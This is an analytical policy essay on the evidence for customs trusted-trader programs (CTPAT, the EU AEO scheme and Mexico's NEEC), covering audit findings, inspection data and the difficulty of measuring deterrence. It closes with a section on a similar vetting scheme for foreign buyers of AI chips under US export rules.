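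The Department of Homeland Security accepted all six of the 2026 recommendations on CBP's behalf. CBP is to:

1. collect complete data on members' incidents, including those that field offices find or members report;
2. set criteria for investigations and penalties, and require staff to document their decisions;
3. correct its enforcement records;
4. create a process for reviewing the security criteria every year;
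5. match its staff to its workload in an annual plan;
6. write a five-year plan with goals and measures for results, which CTPAT lacks.

The department said the annual plan would cover work on security incidents, which CBP had never projected. Members had about 1,040 recorded incidents in fiscal 2024, so following the existing guidance exactly would have required six to seven analyses for each of the program's 157 employees, on top of their validations. A rule that reserves full analyses for serious or repeated incidents seems more realistic.

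CBP has a fairly good record of carrying out recommendations. By 2017 it had implemented those from 2008, and it later dealt with those from 2017. But some problems have returned in a new form. In 2005, CBP agreed to keep proper records of its key decisions about members. In 2008, GAO found that CBP's new records system lacked 13 of the 27 items needed to check how promptly CBP had processed members, and the 2026 audit found that CBP had recorded decisions without giving reasons. CBP's acceptance of the latest recommendations is therefore a good sign, but a sample of documented decisions would be stronger evidence.

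### One status, many authorities

American members all deal with a single agency. In the EU, the customs authority of one member state grants AEO status and the other member states recognize it, so a lenient authority exposes the whole EU to the firms it approves.

A firm with serious or repeated infringements of customs or tax rules does not qualify for trusted-trader status. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that the five countries it visited interpreted "serious" and "repeated" differently. A forwarder with several late declarations could be acceptable in one country and not in another, even though the status carries the same benefits in both. This finding doesn't establish that any of the five admitted dangerous firms.

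An authority considering a firm may also need to consult other member states, which can hold information that the authority lacks. The Court found that 94 of 1,071 consultations, or nearly 9 percent, went unanswered. Under EU rules, an authority that gets no reply treats the firm as having met the criteria.

CBP's questionnaire had the opposite default, since a question a specialist skipped looked like a failure. That made CBP's data hard to use, but the European default is riskier because it can let a firm through when another country has evidence against it. The European rule does keep one slow office from holding up an honest firm indefinitely. A second request, or a longer deadline for firms that do a lot of business in the country that hasn't replied, would protect honest firms at less risk.

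The number of bad firms cleared this way may be tiny. If the silent authorities would have objected to 2 percent of the firms, for instance, the default wrongly cleared about two of the 94. But nobody can learn the true percentage from unanswered consultations.

### Continuous access to members' data

Agencies that visit a firm every few years also learn little about what it does between visits. The EU's planned "Trust and Check" status is meant to narrow this gap by giving agencies standing access to firms' systems. The European Parliament approved the reform only in September 2026, so it has no operating record yet.

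With such access, customs could spot changes that it would catch late or miss through periodic visits. If our furniture importer switched to an unvetted trucking company, or its purchase orders listed 300 sofas when its customs declaration listed 200, customs could notice within days. It could also compare a firm's application with how the firm actually operates, which is difficult in a visit of a few hours. But if a bribed driver opens a container and fits a convincing copy of the seal, the firm's records may look normal.

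More data will not help much if nobody has to act on it. CBP's headquarters staff searched seizure records every day and logged the air carrier's incidents as they accumulated. CBP had the information it needed to reconsider the carrier's status, but no clear rule for when to do so. European customs authorities will need such a rule for Trust and Check firms, and will have to agree on which incidents count as serious.

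## How much less members are inspected and what trade gains

The main reward for joining a trusted-trader program is less inspection. CBP has published large figures for this benefit, but in 2017 GAO found that CBP could not use its data to show whether members were getting it. The evidence that trade increases is better, although the most detailed study suggests that faster clearance accounts for little of the increase.

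### What CBP claimed and what GAO found

In its 2014 guide to CTPAT's benefits, CBP told firms that Tier 3 members' entries were 9 times less likely than non-members' to undergo a security examination, and Tier 2 members' about 3.5 times less likely. If officers examined 9 percent of non-members' entries, for example, they would examine 1 percent of Tier 3 members' and about 2.6 percent of Tier 2 members'. In its fiscal 2016 budget request, CBP told Congress that importers in the program were 4 to 6 times less likely to face a security or compliance examination.

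GAO tried to check these claims with CBP's figures for fiscal 2011 to 2015, looking separately at air, truck, sea and rail cargo. Members' shipments did not consistently have lower examination rates, fewer holds or shorter processing times than non-members', and Tier 2 members did not consistently do better than Tier 1 members. The results surprised CTPAT's director and staff, who looked into the data and found errors, including in the 2015 count of examinations on the southwest border.

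The figures came from the Dashboard, a reporting tool CBP built in 2012. Officials said staff had not regularly reviewed its data and, because of competing priorities, had not finished testing the tool. GAO judged the data too unreliable to measure members' benefits and said CBP had probably relied on them since 2012. Members may still have been inspected much less in those years, but CBP could not confirm that they were getting this benefit, which it was promising to attract firms.

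CBP took about two years to fix the problem. It traced the causes of the errors, wrote a new procedure for managing members' benefits and listed the accounts that showed the wrong membership status. GAO closed its recommendation after staff corrected those accounts in March 2019.

Recording the wrong membership status can considerably distort a comparison of inspection rates. Suppose officers examine 1 percent of members' shipments and 4 percent of everyone else's, and the two groups have the same number of shipments. If the system records a tenth of each group's shipments under the other group, the measured rates will be 1.3 and 3.7 percent, and a fourfold difference will look less than threefold. If the targeting system also used the wrong status, some members would have missed out on reduced inspections.

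GAO's account of the repairs says that CBP calculated examination rates by tier and mode of transport, but doesn't give the rates. It therefore shows that CBP improved its records, but not that the figures in the 2014 guide were right. Canada's border agency is more open, since it publishes the ratio between conventional and trusted traders' examination rates every year.

Even an accurate ratio would probably exaggerate the effect of membership, because a large importer with a clean record would get few examinations even if it hadn't joined CTPAT. Researchers have to account for this selection effect to isolate the reduction in examinations that comes from membership.

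*Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) did this for Mexico, using customs records of all the country's exports and imports from 2009 to 2014. Since 2002, Mexico had run a program that gave certain large or approved importers lighter inspection without any security requirements. In 2012 it began certifying firms under a new program, NEEC, with security requirements. About 97 percent of the firms that joined NEEC came from the older program, so the paper mainly compares firms that switched with those that stayed in the older program.

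Each firm's yearly trade in a given product with a given country counted as inspected only if every customs declaration involved at least one physical inspection. On that strict measure, joining NEEC lowered the inspection rate by 2.6 percentage points for exports and 1.1 points for imports. Firms in the comparison group already had some relief from inspections, so these figures show only the extra relief that came with the security certification. They can't be converted into a ratio like CBP's.

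### Uneven benefits in Europe

In a European Court of Auditors survey of AEOs, only 60 percent had noticed fewer controls, Agence Europe reported. Forty-nine percent said customs gave them advance notice of controls, and 35 percent said it gave them priority treatment.

These are firms' impressions, and a firm may not notice a change in something rare. If customs used to inspect our furniture importer's cargo every two years and now inspects it every four, the importer might need a decade to be sure of the change. But some of the 40 percent probably did get less than they expected, because the auditors found that some countries gave AEO benefits only to firms with particular roles in the supply chain.

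Another member state halved controls for all AEOs. That makes the benefit predictable, but a firm that barely qualified gets the same reduction as one with excellent security.

Advance notice of an inspection can help an honest importer rearrange a delivery, but a smuggler might use it to abandon the container or warn accomplices. An agency can limit this risk by withholding notice when it suspects a serious violation.

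### Why a low examination rate is not a security result

An examination rate measures how often officers choose to examine cargo, not how secure the cargo is. If CBP stopped examining members' cargo, the gap between members' and non-members' rates would be as wide as possible, but no cargo would be safer. Canada's agency sets a minimum target for this gap, so it counts a wide gap as success. That target is reasonable for a trade benefit, but the agency could meet it whether or not its trusted traders deserved to be trusted.

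Hit rates include what officers found, but comparing members' hit rate with non-members' can still mislead an agency about which group to inspect more, as the following invented figures show.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations prompted by tips | 200 | 200 |
| Violations found in them | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Examinations prompted by risk scores | 800 | 3,800 |
| Violations found in them | 8 (1%) | 76 (2%) |
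| Average hit rate | 4.8% | 2.9% |

The agency would expect to find fewer violations if it shifted examinations from non-members to members, even though members have the higher average hit rate. Officers already follow up every tip, so any additional examinations of members would have to be prompted by risk scores, and those find violations twice as often among non-members. If the agency moved 500 of these score-prompted examinations from non-members to members, it would expect to find 5 more violations among members and 10 fewer among non-members. Members' average is higher only because tips prompted a fifth of their examinations, compared with a twentieth of non-members'.

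To divide inspections well, an agency needs to know how likely the next examination in each group is to find something. Economists call this the marginal hit rate. It is usually lower than the average because officers open the most suspicious containers first. The 1 and 2 percent in the table are averages over hundreds of examinations, so the rate for the next container may be lower. An agency could estimate the marginal rate by examining slightly more containers than usual in some randomly chosen weeks and recording what the extra examinations found.

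### What random samples have shown about targeting

CTPAT membership lowers a shipment's risk score, so both the benefit to members and the risk to border security depend on how the score works. The natural way to test the score is to compare its selections with random inspections. If officers find violations in 2 percent of the shipments selected by score and 0.5 percent of those selected at random, the score quadruples the rate at which they find violations.

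CBP could have made this comparison long ago. Its Compliance Measurement Program randomly selects shipments to inspect for compliance with trade and supply chain security laws. According to GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections*, CBP was still planning in 2006 to compare its random inspections with its targeting. That April, a consulting firm gave CBP a method for calculating how much better or worse the targeting system did than random selection. GAO considered the method sound enough to use with caution, but the report containing that assessment is not public because it includes sensitive information.

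Of the sea shipments in which officers found a potential threat from summer 2011 to spring 2012, CBP's targeting system had rated only 6.3 percent as high-risk and the rest as medium or low risk, according to a later GAO audit.

Officers found those other shipments because the score is only one reason to examine cargo. They must review every medium- and high-risk shipment, and hold the high-risk ones for examination unless research shows the risk is lower than it seemed. They also choose some shipments themselves, based on experience and on sources such as business records. Some ports examine a portion of containers whatever their score, such as every seventh one off a ship.

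The 6.3 percent is probably too high as an estimate for all threats, because the calculation leaves out threats that officers missed. Officers examine most high-risk shipments but few others, so they are more likely to miss a threat in a low-scoring container.

Whether the score beats chance depends on what share of harmless shipments also get a high score. If 1 percent did, a shipment with a threat would be about six times as likely as a harmless one to get a high score. If 6 percent did, CBP would do almost as well by choosing shipments at random.

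Because the score misses most threats, and officers found most of them by other means, lowering CTPAT members' scores may reduce security only slightly. But redirecting the spared inspections to whatever scores highest would also achieve less than CBP assumes when it argues for the program. Officers' own research may be a better guide to what to inspect.

CBP seems to have known little about how accurate its scores were. Before it updated the targeting rules in early 2011, it developed five versions and compared how many shipments each would rate as high-risk, and therefore how much work each would create. It had no documents showing that the version it chose was more accurate than the old one. Officials said they would calculate accuracy for the next update, due to begin in the fall of 2012.

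These figures also use stand-ins for threats. No one had found a real terrorist threat in a container, so the consulting firm defined a set of shipments whose contents or circumstances resembled those a terrorist shipment might have. CBP had no way to check how accurate the resemblance was.

Random samples can't solve that problem. If officers opened 10,000 containers at random and found no weapon, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. About 12 million cargo shipments arrived by sea in fiscal 2013, according to GAO, so there could still be anywhere from zero to roughly 3,600 shipments carrying a weapon each year.

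Random samples are more useful for ordinary contraband, but they must be large, and officers must record whether each shipment came from a member.

### Where the spared inspections went

As the break-even arithmetic showed, much depends on whether agencies shift the inspections they save to riskier cargo. CBP says it does this. The audits contain some mixed evidence about what officers do when they have fewer examinations.

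In fiscal 2008, CBP missed its target for the share of sea containers it scanned. The Department of Homeland Security said this was partly because new targeting rules had marked fewer shipments as high-risk, which reduced mandatory examinations. Officers did not make up the difference with discretionary examinations. CBP then planned to increase those, and it beat the target in each of the next three years. In fiscal 2011 it scanned 4.13 percent of containers, against a goal of 3.80 percent.

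That drop came from a rule change unrelated to CTPAT, but lower scores for members work the same way. They remove some examinations that officers would otherwise have to do and let them decide what to do instead. In 2008, officers apparently did less for a while. The number of scans later recovered, but that doesn't show that officers aimed them at riskier cargo, because a port that scans every seventh container also helps to meet the target.

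CTPAT may also give officers more time for extra searches, because members' lower scores could shorten the list of assigned work. At five of the six targeting units that GAO visited, officers said they ran such searches once they had finished their assigned work, for example for a particular commodity or country of origin. GAO did not measure how much time CTPAT had freed or what the extra searches found.

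CBP's records from that period would have made this hard to establish. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG 2010) found no way to confirm that officers had properly or consistently followed procedures when they examined shipments or waived examinations. An agency that can't show why officers opened one container and released another can't show that the examination replaced one that a member had avoided.

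Mexico has more precise figures on the time saved. Carballo and colleagues estimated that NEEC's lighter inspections saved Mexican customs about $520,000 a year, the pay of roughly 44 inspectors. But five officials spent almost two working weeks on each application. This work cost about $422,000 a year in total, leaving a net saving of almost $100,000.

The researchers counted the remainder as a saving for the government and did not examine whether inspectors opened more containers from other firms. If the agency had to pay for certification out of its inspection budget, it could have redirected only about a fifth of what it saved.

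None of this evidence shows that officers used the examinations members avoided to examine something riskier. An agency could document this fairly simply. Suppose its examinations of members' cargo fall from 5,000 to 2,000 a year while its examinations of other cargo rise from 5,000 to 8,000. The agency has clearly moved its effort. It would then have to compare the violations found in the extra 3,000 examinations with those officers used to find in the 3,000 they gave up. If the extra examinations found 60 violations and the old ones had found 30, the agency would be finding 30 more violations a year with the same number of examinations.

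### Exports from certified firms in Mexico

The same Mexican study has the most detailed evidence on trade. By 2014, NEEC had certified more than 400 firms, only 1.4 percent of the country's exporters but the source of 40 percent of its exports. Large firms like these may grow for many reasons besides certification, so Carballo and colleagues compared narrow categories of exports, such as one firm's sales of refrigerators to Chile. They controlled for any change that affected all of a firm's exports in a given year, or all Mexican exports of a product to a given country.

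In the main analysis, certification raised exports by about 73 percent. The paper also reports this as 2.8 extra percentage points of annual growth, which is much smaller and doesn't follow from the equation as written. Other versions of the analysis produced very different estimates.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated increase in exports |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 73% |
| Giving larger streams of trade more weight | 44% |
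| Firms that were not also in CTPAT | 46% |
| Without removing changes that affected the whole firm | 22% |
| Half-yearly data, compared within the same stream and year | 15% |
| Without removing any other changes | 14% |

The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because the main analysis defines certified trade poorly. Suppose a firm gets its certificate on 1 July. It ships refrigerators to Texas every month, but sent only one shipment to Chile that year, in March. The study counts that year's Texas trade as certified and the Chilean trade as uncertified. If sales to a country grow, the firm ships there more often, so at least one shipment is more likely to leave after 1 July. Growing trade is therefore more likely to count as certified, even if certification has no effect on growth.

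The main analysis removes any change that affected the whole firm, so it depends on these differences between a firm's streams of trade. The researchers got a similar result when they counted trade as certified only if more than half of the year's shipments left under the certificate. That helps a little, but streams that stopped before July would still be in the uncertified group.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending that certification had happened one or two years earlier than it did. If certified trade had already been growing unusually fast, the test would have found an effect at the fake dates too. The estimates for those dates were about 15 and 17 percent. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, but both are about as large as the lowest estimates in the table. A real effect on exports is plausible, but 73 percent is not a reliable estimate of its size.

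Lighter inspection explains very little of certification's estimated effect on exports. Certification shortened the time that exports spent in customs by about 2.6 percent. In the study, a 1 percent cut in that time is associated with about 0.4 percent more exports, so faster clearance would add only about 1 percent to exports. Accounting for customs delays barely changed the estimate.

They suggest that foreign buyers also treat certification as a sign that a supplier is reliable. As evidence, they found larger effects in distant countries, where buyers know Mexican firms less well, and in countries that have their own trusted-trader programs. Neither difference is large compared with its margin of error.

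If they are right, governments could get much of the trade gain with only a small cut in inspections. A buyer who values the certificate as proof of good management has no reason to care whether customs opens 1 percent of the supplier's containers or 3 percent. Governments may still need to offer fewer inspections to persuade firms to apply.

If certification serves as a mark of quality, certified firms might simply take customers from uncertified ones, leaving the country's total trade unchanged. The study tested this by comparing certified exports with other exports of similar goods to the same countries, and with exports of different goods to different countries. The first gap should have been wider if certified firms were taking customers from Mexican rivals, but the two gaps were almost identical.

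The Mexican records also contain evidence about which kinds of firms joined NEEC. Customs noted whether each shipment had an irregularity and how serious it was. From 2009 to 2011, before NEEC certified anyone, the firms that would later join already had a better record than other firms trading the same products with the same countries. The paper doesn't report whether their record improved further after they joined, although the same data could help answer that.

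### Costs, savings and satisfaction

CBP estimates that reduced examinations saved CTPAT members over $47 million in fiscal 2024, according to CT Strategies' *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*. Expeditors, a freight company, gives the figure as $47.3 million in its summary, *CBP Publishes CTPAT 2024 Annual Report*. If all of that went to the program's roughly 3,300 importers, it would average about $14,000 each.

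To make any such estimate, CBP must assume how often officers would have examined these firms without the program. If it assumes the same rate as for non-members, it credits CTPAT with savings that careful firms would have had anyway. A CTPAT member suggested the measure in 2015, and CBP began gathering data for it in fiscal 2016, but officials told GAO that they would have to recheck the data because of the problems with the Dashboard.

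Members also get a benefit that the savings figure may not include. When CBP picks one container from a shipment of ten for examination, a non-member's other nine have to wait at the port. Importers at Tier 2 or 3 that also take part in a related compliance program can move theirs to their own premises, as long as the containers stay sealed until the examination is over. Our furniture importer would avoid days of storage fees. But CBP is trusting it to keep nine containers sealed when they came from a shipment that had seemed worth checking.

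Membership has costs too. An Inter-American Development Bank survey of about 140 trusted traders in Latin America, cited by Carballo and colleagues, found that the median firm spent $22,500 to get certified and $10,000 a year to stay certified. The initial cost ranged from under $5,000 to over $1 million.

These costs fall hardest on small firms. Suppose membership lowers an importer's examination rate from 4 to 1 percent and each examination costs $1,000. To recover $10,000 a year through fewer examinations alone, the importer would have to bring in more than 330 containers a year. This may be one reason smaller firms rarely join.

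Most CTPAT members still seem satisfied. In the 2020 survey, 96 percent said they would probably stay in the program long term, according to CT Strategies. The full assessment by Gina and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweigh the costs, but it also reported that some members had not seen certain benefits, including fewer examinations and shorter waits at the border.

A firm can have good reason to stay even if officers examine its cargo as often as before. Many members expected to lose business if they left, and some had joined because a contract required it. The survey also covered only current members, so it missed firms that left because they got too little in return. The 96 percent figure is therefore a better measure of how members feel than of what the program is worth to a typical firm.

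Members' own records may be more useful than their opinions. About 68 percent said they tracked measures related to the program, mainly how often CBP inspected them, their security incidents and how long they took to cross the border. CBP could check its own figures by asking a sample of importers for their inspection records from before and after they joined.

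## Why deterrence is hard to measure

Even complete inspection records would cover only attempted smuggling. Trusted-trader programs are also supposed to deter people from trying, but agencies have almost no data on whether they do. Aviation security has the same problem on a larger scale. For example, US air marshals, whose job is largely to deter attacks, cost about 20 times as much as CTPAT.

### Attempts that never happen

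Suppose a smuggler considers hiding drugs in our furniture importer's container, hears that its staff check every seal, and gives up. CBP's records would look the same if no smuggler had considered it. To measure deterrence, CBP would need to know how many people would have tried smuggling without the program, but no one records that number.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, had tested how well several of its countermeasures detected threats but hadn't measured how well any of them deterred attacks. Air marshals, who travel armed on certain flights, cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015. As evidence that they deter attacks, officials cited the lack of hijackings of US carriers' planes since 2002. But they couldn't show that air marshals were the reason, and hardened cockpit doors or passenger screening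 could explain it instead.

The absence of hijackings could also be luck. If there were no air marshals and hijackings happened about once a decade on average, there would still be a 22 percent chance of none in 15 years.

TSA officials had a better clue in a 2014 article in an online al-Qaeda magazine, which urged attackers to avoid airports with a certain countermeasure. The article is direct evidence that the countermeasure affected attackers' plans, but attackers could follow its advice and still target other airports.

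### What a fall in seizures can mean

The number of seizures depends on how many people try to smuggle and what share of them officers catch. In the invented example below, officers made 100 seizures last year. The other rows show four scenarios for this year.

| | Attempts | Share caught | Seizures | Violations that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Fewer attempts | 800 | 10% | 80 | 720 |
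| Worse detection | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 920 |
| More attempts, much worse detection | 1,600 | 5% | 80 | 1,520 |
| Fewer attempts, better detection | 600 | 20% | 120 | 480 |

An agency that saw seizures fall from 100 to 80 couldn't tell whether smuggling had dropped by a fifth or risen by more than half. In the bottom row, the contraband getting through falls by almost half, but seizures go up. Lighter inspection of members adds to the problem because it reduces seizures from their cargo even if the program deters nobody.

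Seizures also vary for reasons that have little to do with any one program. According to GAO, CBP recorded 1,589 incidents involving arms, ammunition or explosives in fiscal 2021, 697 in 2022 and 2,522 in 2024. CTPAT's budget was the same in all three years. Someone who compared only 2021 with 2022 would have seen a 56 percent fall and might have credited it to the program they were studying.

### Violations that move elsewhere

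When a route becomes harder to use, some smugglers will look for another. Jackson (2007) warns in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat* that terrorist groups also change their behavior when defenses limit what they can do.

Displacement is hard to detect because violations that leave one place can spread thinly over many others. Suppose an agency could count every violation, and violations in members' cargo fell from 1,200 one year to 1,000 the next. That drop is more than four times as large as chance would typically produce. If the other 200 violations moved evenly to 20 routes that each had 1,000 before, each route would gain only 10, while chance alone would typically move its count by about 45. The agency would see what looks like a clear success in members' cargo and nothing unusual on the other routes.

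Adding up the other routes doesn't help much, because their total rises from 20,000 to 20,200, and chance alone would typically move it by about 200.

Displacement can make the public safer if terrorists give up on a container and turn to a plan that is less deadly or easier to detect. *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) discusses the opposite case, called risk transfer, in which deterring an attack on one target may increase the danger to another, possibly one that the defender values highly. To judge a program's overall effect, an agency therefore needs to know how many violations left and where they went.

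### How many inspections it would take

Random inspections can show how common violations are, but they show little about very rare ones. If a share *p* of containers hold a violation, the chance that *n* random inspections all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* inspections with no violations found, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*.

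If officers inspect 300 shipments at random and find no weapons, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, they would have to inspect 3 million shipments and find none. With 12 million sea shipments a year, even that result would be compatible with 12 weapons a year.

Comparing two groups takes more inspections still. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number of random inspections needed in each group is about:

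*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' violation rates. The table applies the formula to a program that halves violations.

| Rate without the program | Rate with it | Random inspections needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 47 million |

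When violations are rare, officers must find about 47 in one group and half as many in the other to distinguish a halved violation rate from chance. The rarer the violations, the more containers they must open to find that many.

Terrorist attacks are far too rare for this method, and a long period without one is weak evidence that a program works. CTPAT is almost 25 years old. Suppose that without it, terrorists would attack through a shipping container once every 25 years on average, and that the program halves that rate. The chance of 25 years without an attack would be 61 percent with the program and 37 percent without it. That difference is too small to persuade anyone who had good reasons to doubt the program.

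### Why drug smuggling is an imperfect stand-in

Drug cases are common enough to count. GAO found 63,372 drug violations in CBP's seizure records for fiscal 2020 to 2024. But drug smugglers respond to different incentives than terrorists do.

Suppose a load of drugs costs $200,000 to buy and ship, and sells for $1 million. Sending it pays on average as long as the chance of losing it is below 80 percent. If better security raised that chance from 5 to 10 percent, a smuggler who cared only about profit would carry on. A terrorist group with a single weapon can't spread its losses over many loads, so it might give up at odds a drug smuggler would accept. But it might go ahead anyway if it thought even a failed attack would cause panic. A program could therefore deter either group without deterring the other.

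Experts have disagreed about whether terrorists can be deterred. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, quotes a 2002 RAND report that called deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism. *Deterring Terrorism*, an article in *International Security*, addresses three arguments for that view: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their goals above anything a state could threaten, and that nobody can find them. It argues that each is either wrong or doesn't have the implications people draw from it.

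Container security can deter attackers by making failure more likely, which matters to someone who doesn't fear prison but doesn't want to waste a weapon. Even if terrorists were impossible to find and had nothing to lose, that would mainly weaken threats of punishment. CTPAT therefore plausibly deters some terrorists, but nobody knows how many.

### What agencies measure instead

US law requires CTPAT to have a five-year plan with outcome-based goals and performance measures. One such goal might be a lower violation rate in random inspections of members' cargo. But CBP has not published a strategic plan for the program since November 2004.

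GAO recommended a strategic plan for the program in 2003 and outcome-based measures in 2005. In 2008 it found that CBP still couldn't tell from its measures how much the program improved supply chain security, and suggested that CBP look for better measures in the information it already gathers when it processes members.

In May 2025, CTPAT officials told GAO that senior officials had instructed them not to write a plan because the program would be part of a wider plan for CBP's Office of Field Operations. That office didn't have a plan either, though it said in August that it would release one by the end of the year. Officials gave the example of a milestone for CTPAT staff to take part in more supply chain security events to share information, but staff could meet it without preventing any smuggling.

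The EU has similar gaps. Its indicators for the AEO program cover AEOs' share of trade and how often customs checks them. The European Court of Auditors found that the program lacked quantitative targets. Member states don't have to supply the data, and between 9 and 26 of them did, according to Agence Europe.

The program's figures can change just because different countries report each year. Suppose nine countries inspect 1 percent of AEOs' consignments and seventeen others inspect 3 percent. If only the nine report one year and all 26 report the next, the average across countries rises from 1 to 2.3 percent, even though no country's inspection rate has changed. The auditors recommended that the EU improve how it measures the program's performance, and the European Commission (2023) welcomed their report.

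TSA also counted activity. It reported that in fiscal 2015 it checked every passenger record it received, more than 816 million in all, against watch lists, but it could not measure how many listed people the checks missed. For air marshals, it used an index of how well they met their targets for covering flights. An agency needs these figures to manage its staff, but they don't show whether anyone abandoned an attack.

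In 2003, the White House's Office of Management and Budget advised agencies that run deterrence programs to use proxy measures closely tied to the outcome they want. For CTPAT, one proxy might be the share of members whose seals pass a surprise check. But a proxy is useful only if it is linked to the outcome, and a plausible link can have little evidence to support it. TSA, for example, trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. GAO reviewed the 178 sources TSA cited for its list of signs and found that 175 gave no valid evidence for the signs they were supposed to support.

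After GAO's 2017 report, TSA studied deterrence. From 2018 to 2021, its analysts looked at how attackers respond to countermeasures that are more or less visible, frequent, credible, predictable and easy to avoid. In 2021, the Department of Homeland Security also studied whether it could measure the deterrent effect of dogs that screen passengers. TSA said it had used the findings in decisions, such as whether to require screening for aviation workers. GAO then closed its recommendation, which had asked TSA only to explore and pursue methods of measuring deterrence. GAO's account of the studies doesn't estimate how many attacks any countermeasure deters.

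### Partial substitutes

Random samples are the best available substitute, because a fall in the violation rate they show can't come from officers getting worse at choosing which containers to open. But officers must search equally thoroughly each time, or worse searches will look like less smuggling. A sample also can't show whether smugglers gave up or switched to a route it doesn't cover. An agency that can't afford 47,000 random inspections in a year could combine results from several years, as long as conditions hadn't changed too much.

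Covert tests, in which testers try to get prohibited items past officers, measure how often officers detect such items. An agency could use this detection rate to estimate the number of smuggling attempts. If officers make 100 seizures and their detection rate in tests is 10 percent, the estimate is about 1,000 attempts. But if the tests wrongly put the rate at 20 percent, the estimate would be only 500.

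In fiscal 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's tests of screeners at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. GAO reported in 2016 that TSA had concluded its earlier pass rates were probably too high. TSA headquarters has since run its own tests to check the local results. A customs agency would need a similar check, and tests that resemble what real smugglers do.

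Covert testers could also provide some evidence about deterrence. Researchers at a center funded by the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that TSA could let testers choose their own method of attack and see which countermeasures they avoid. This fits Morral and Jackson's framework for measuring the relative deterrent value of alternative security systems. It is easier to find out which of two defenses an attacker would rather face than to count the attacks each one deters. But testers don't risk prison, and they may know much more about the defenses than smugglers do.

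Interviews with convicted smugglers would show how real offenders choose. Researchers could ask them which firms they avoided and why, and whether they knew which firms belonged to CTPAT. If they didn't know, membership itself can't have deterred them, although the members' fences and seals might have. The main weakness is that the interviews would miss people who gave up before committing a crime. The smugglers interviewed may also say whatever they think will help their case.

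The prices smugglers pay could also provide evidence about deterrence. If bribing a member's driver costs $15,000 and bribing another company's driver costs $10,000, members' drivers may be harder to corrupt. Or smugglers may pay more because officers open members' containers less often, which would mean the program attracts smugglers. To tell which, investigators would need to know whether smugglers were using members' cargo more or less than before. Investigators usually learn about prices from informants and individual cases, so their figures may not be typical.

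Sudden changes in inspection can separate the effects of detection and deterrence, because smugglers need time to notice them. Suppose CBP doubles its examinations of members' cargo at a few ports without announcing it. Seizures should rise at first, because smugglers are still sending the same loads. If seizures then fall while examinations stay high and just as well targeted, some smugglers have probably stopped or moved elsewhere.

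CBP should choose the ports at random. If it chose ports that had just had a large seizure, smugglers might already have been leaving them. It would also need large samples to confirm a modest effect. Confirming a fall in the violation rate from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would take about 35,000 random inspections before the fall and the same number after it.

Analysts can estimate what deterrence would be worth. *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* builds on standard risk analysis, which combines the threat of an attack, the target's vulnerability and the consequences. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that terrorists will attempt an attack, an 80 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and $1 billion of damage if it does. The expected loss is $80 million a year. A program that cuts the chance of success to 60 percent reduces the loss to $60 million,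 and if it also halves the chance of an attempt, the loss falls to $30 million. Deterrence then accounts for $30 million of the $50 million benefit. But the analyst had to assume that the program halves the chance of an attempt, and CBP doesn't know what effect its program has on attempts.

### Whether an unmeasured effect may still be real

Trusted-trader programs may deter violations even though nobody has measured the effect. A small study would probably miss even a large effect. If membership halved the violation rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, and officers inspected 1,000 randomly chosen containers from members and 1,000 from non-members, they would have about a one in four chance of detecting the difference.

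A deterrent effect could be large enough to justify the program and still be too small to detect in practice. In the earlier break-even example, where officers did nothing with the inspections they saved, members had to reduce their violations by about 8 percent to make up for lighter inspection. Detecting a drop that size from a violation rate of 1 percent would take about 233,000 random inspections in each group.

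This defense supports the opposite claim equally well. Lighter inspection may attract smugglers to members' cargo, and an 8 percent increase in violations would be just as hard to detect. CBP therefore can't conclude that the program deters smugglers just because nobody can show otherwise, since neither the size nor the direction of the effect is known.

CBP can still check whether the conditions for deterrence exist. Smugglers have to believe that members' cargo is harder to use, and members have to keep up the security practices that make it harder. CBP has investigated incidents inconsistently, which gives members less reason to keep up those practices. Interviews and surprise checks of members' security would be much cheaper than hundreds of thousands of inspections. If they showed that the conditions were missing, it would be hard to claim that the program deters smuggling.

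By the break-even condition, however, a lower violation rate among members than among other firms can justify inspecting members less, even if deterrence can't be shown. That gap may be much easier to establish. If members had a violation rate of 0.25 percent and other firms 1 percent, about 1,700 random inspections in each group would probably be enough to show that members' rate was lower. CBP would have to repeat the inspections, since smugglers could move into members' cargo later. If members' rate doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, CBP would need about 9,400 random inspections of their cargo before the change and as many after it to have a good chance of noticing.

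## What evidence a scheme for pre-verified compute customers would need

Trusted-trader programs cover thousands of firms and millions of shipments, yet their effects are still hard to measure. A scheme for buyers of AI chips might have only a few hundred members, so it would produce much less data. But it would have an advantage over customs because an auditor could go back and check that a chip is still in its rack, where it may stay for years, whereas a container passes through a port once.

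### The rules at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, created a close equivalent of CTPAT in October 2024. Under its Data Center Validated End-User program, a foreign data center that passed a review could receive AI chips without a separate license for each export. BIS expected about ten applications. According to the Federal Register (2024), applicants had to list their current and potential customers, describe their physical and network security, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS also considered whether the host government had given assurances about how the chips would be used. Approved data centers had to report twice a year on the chips they held, how they used them and who their customers were.

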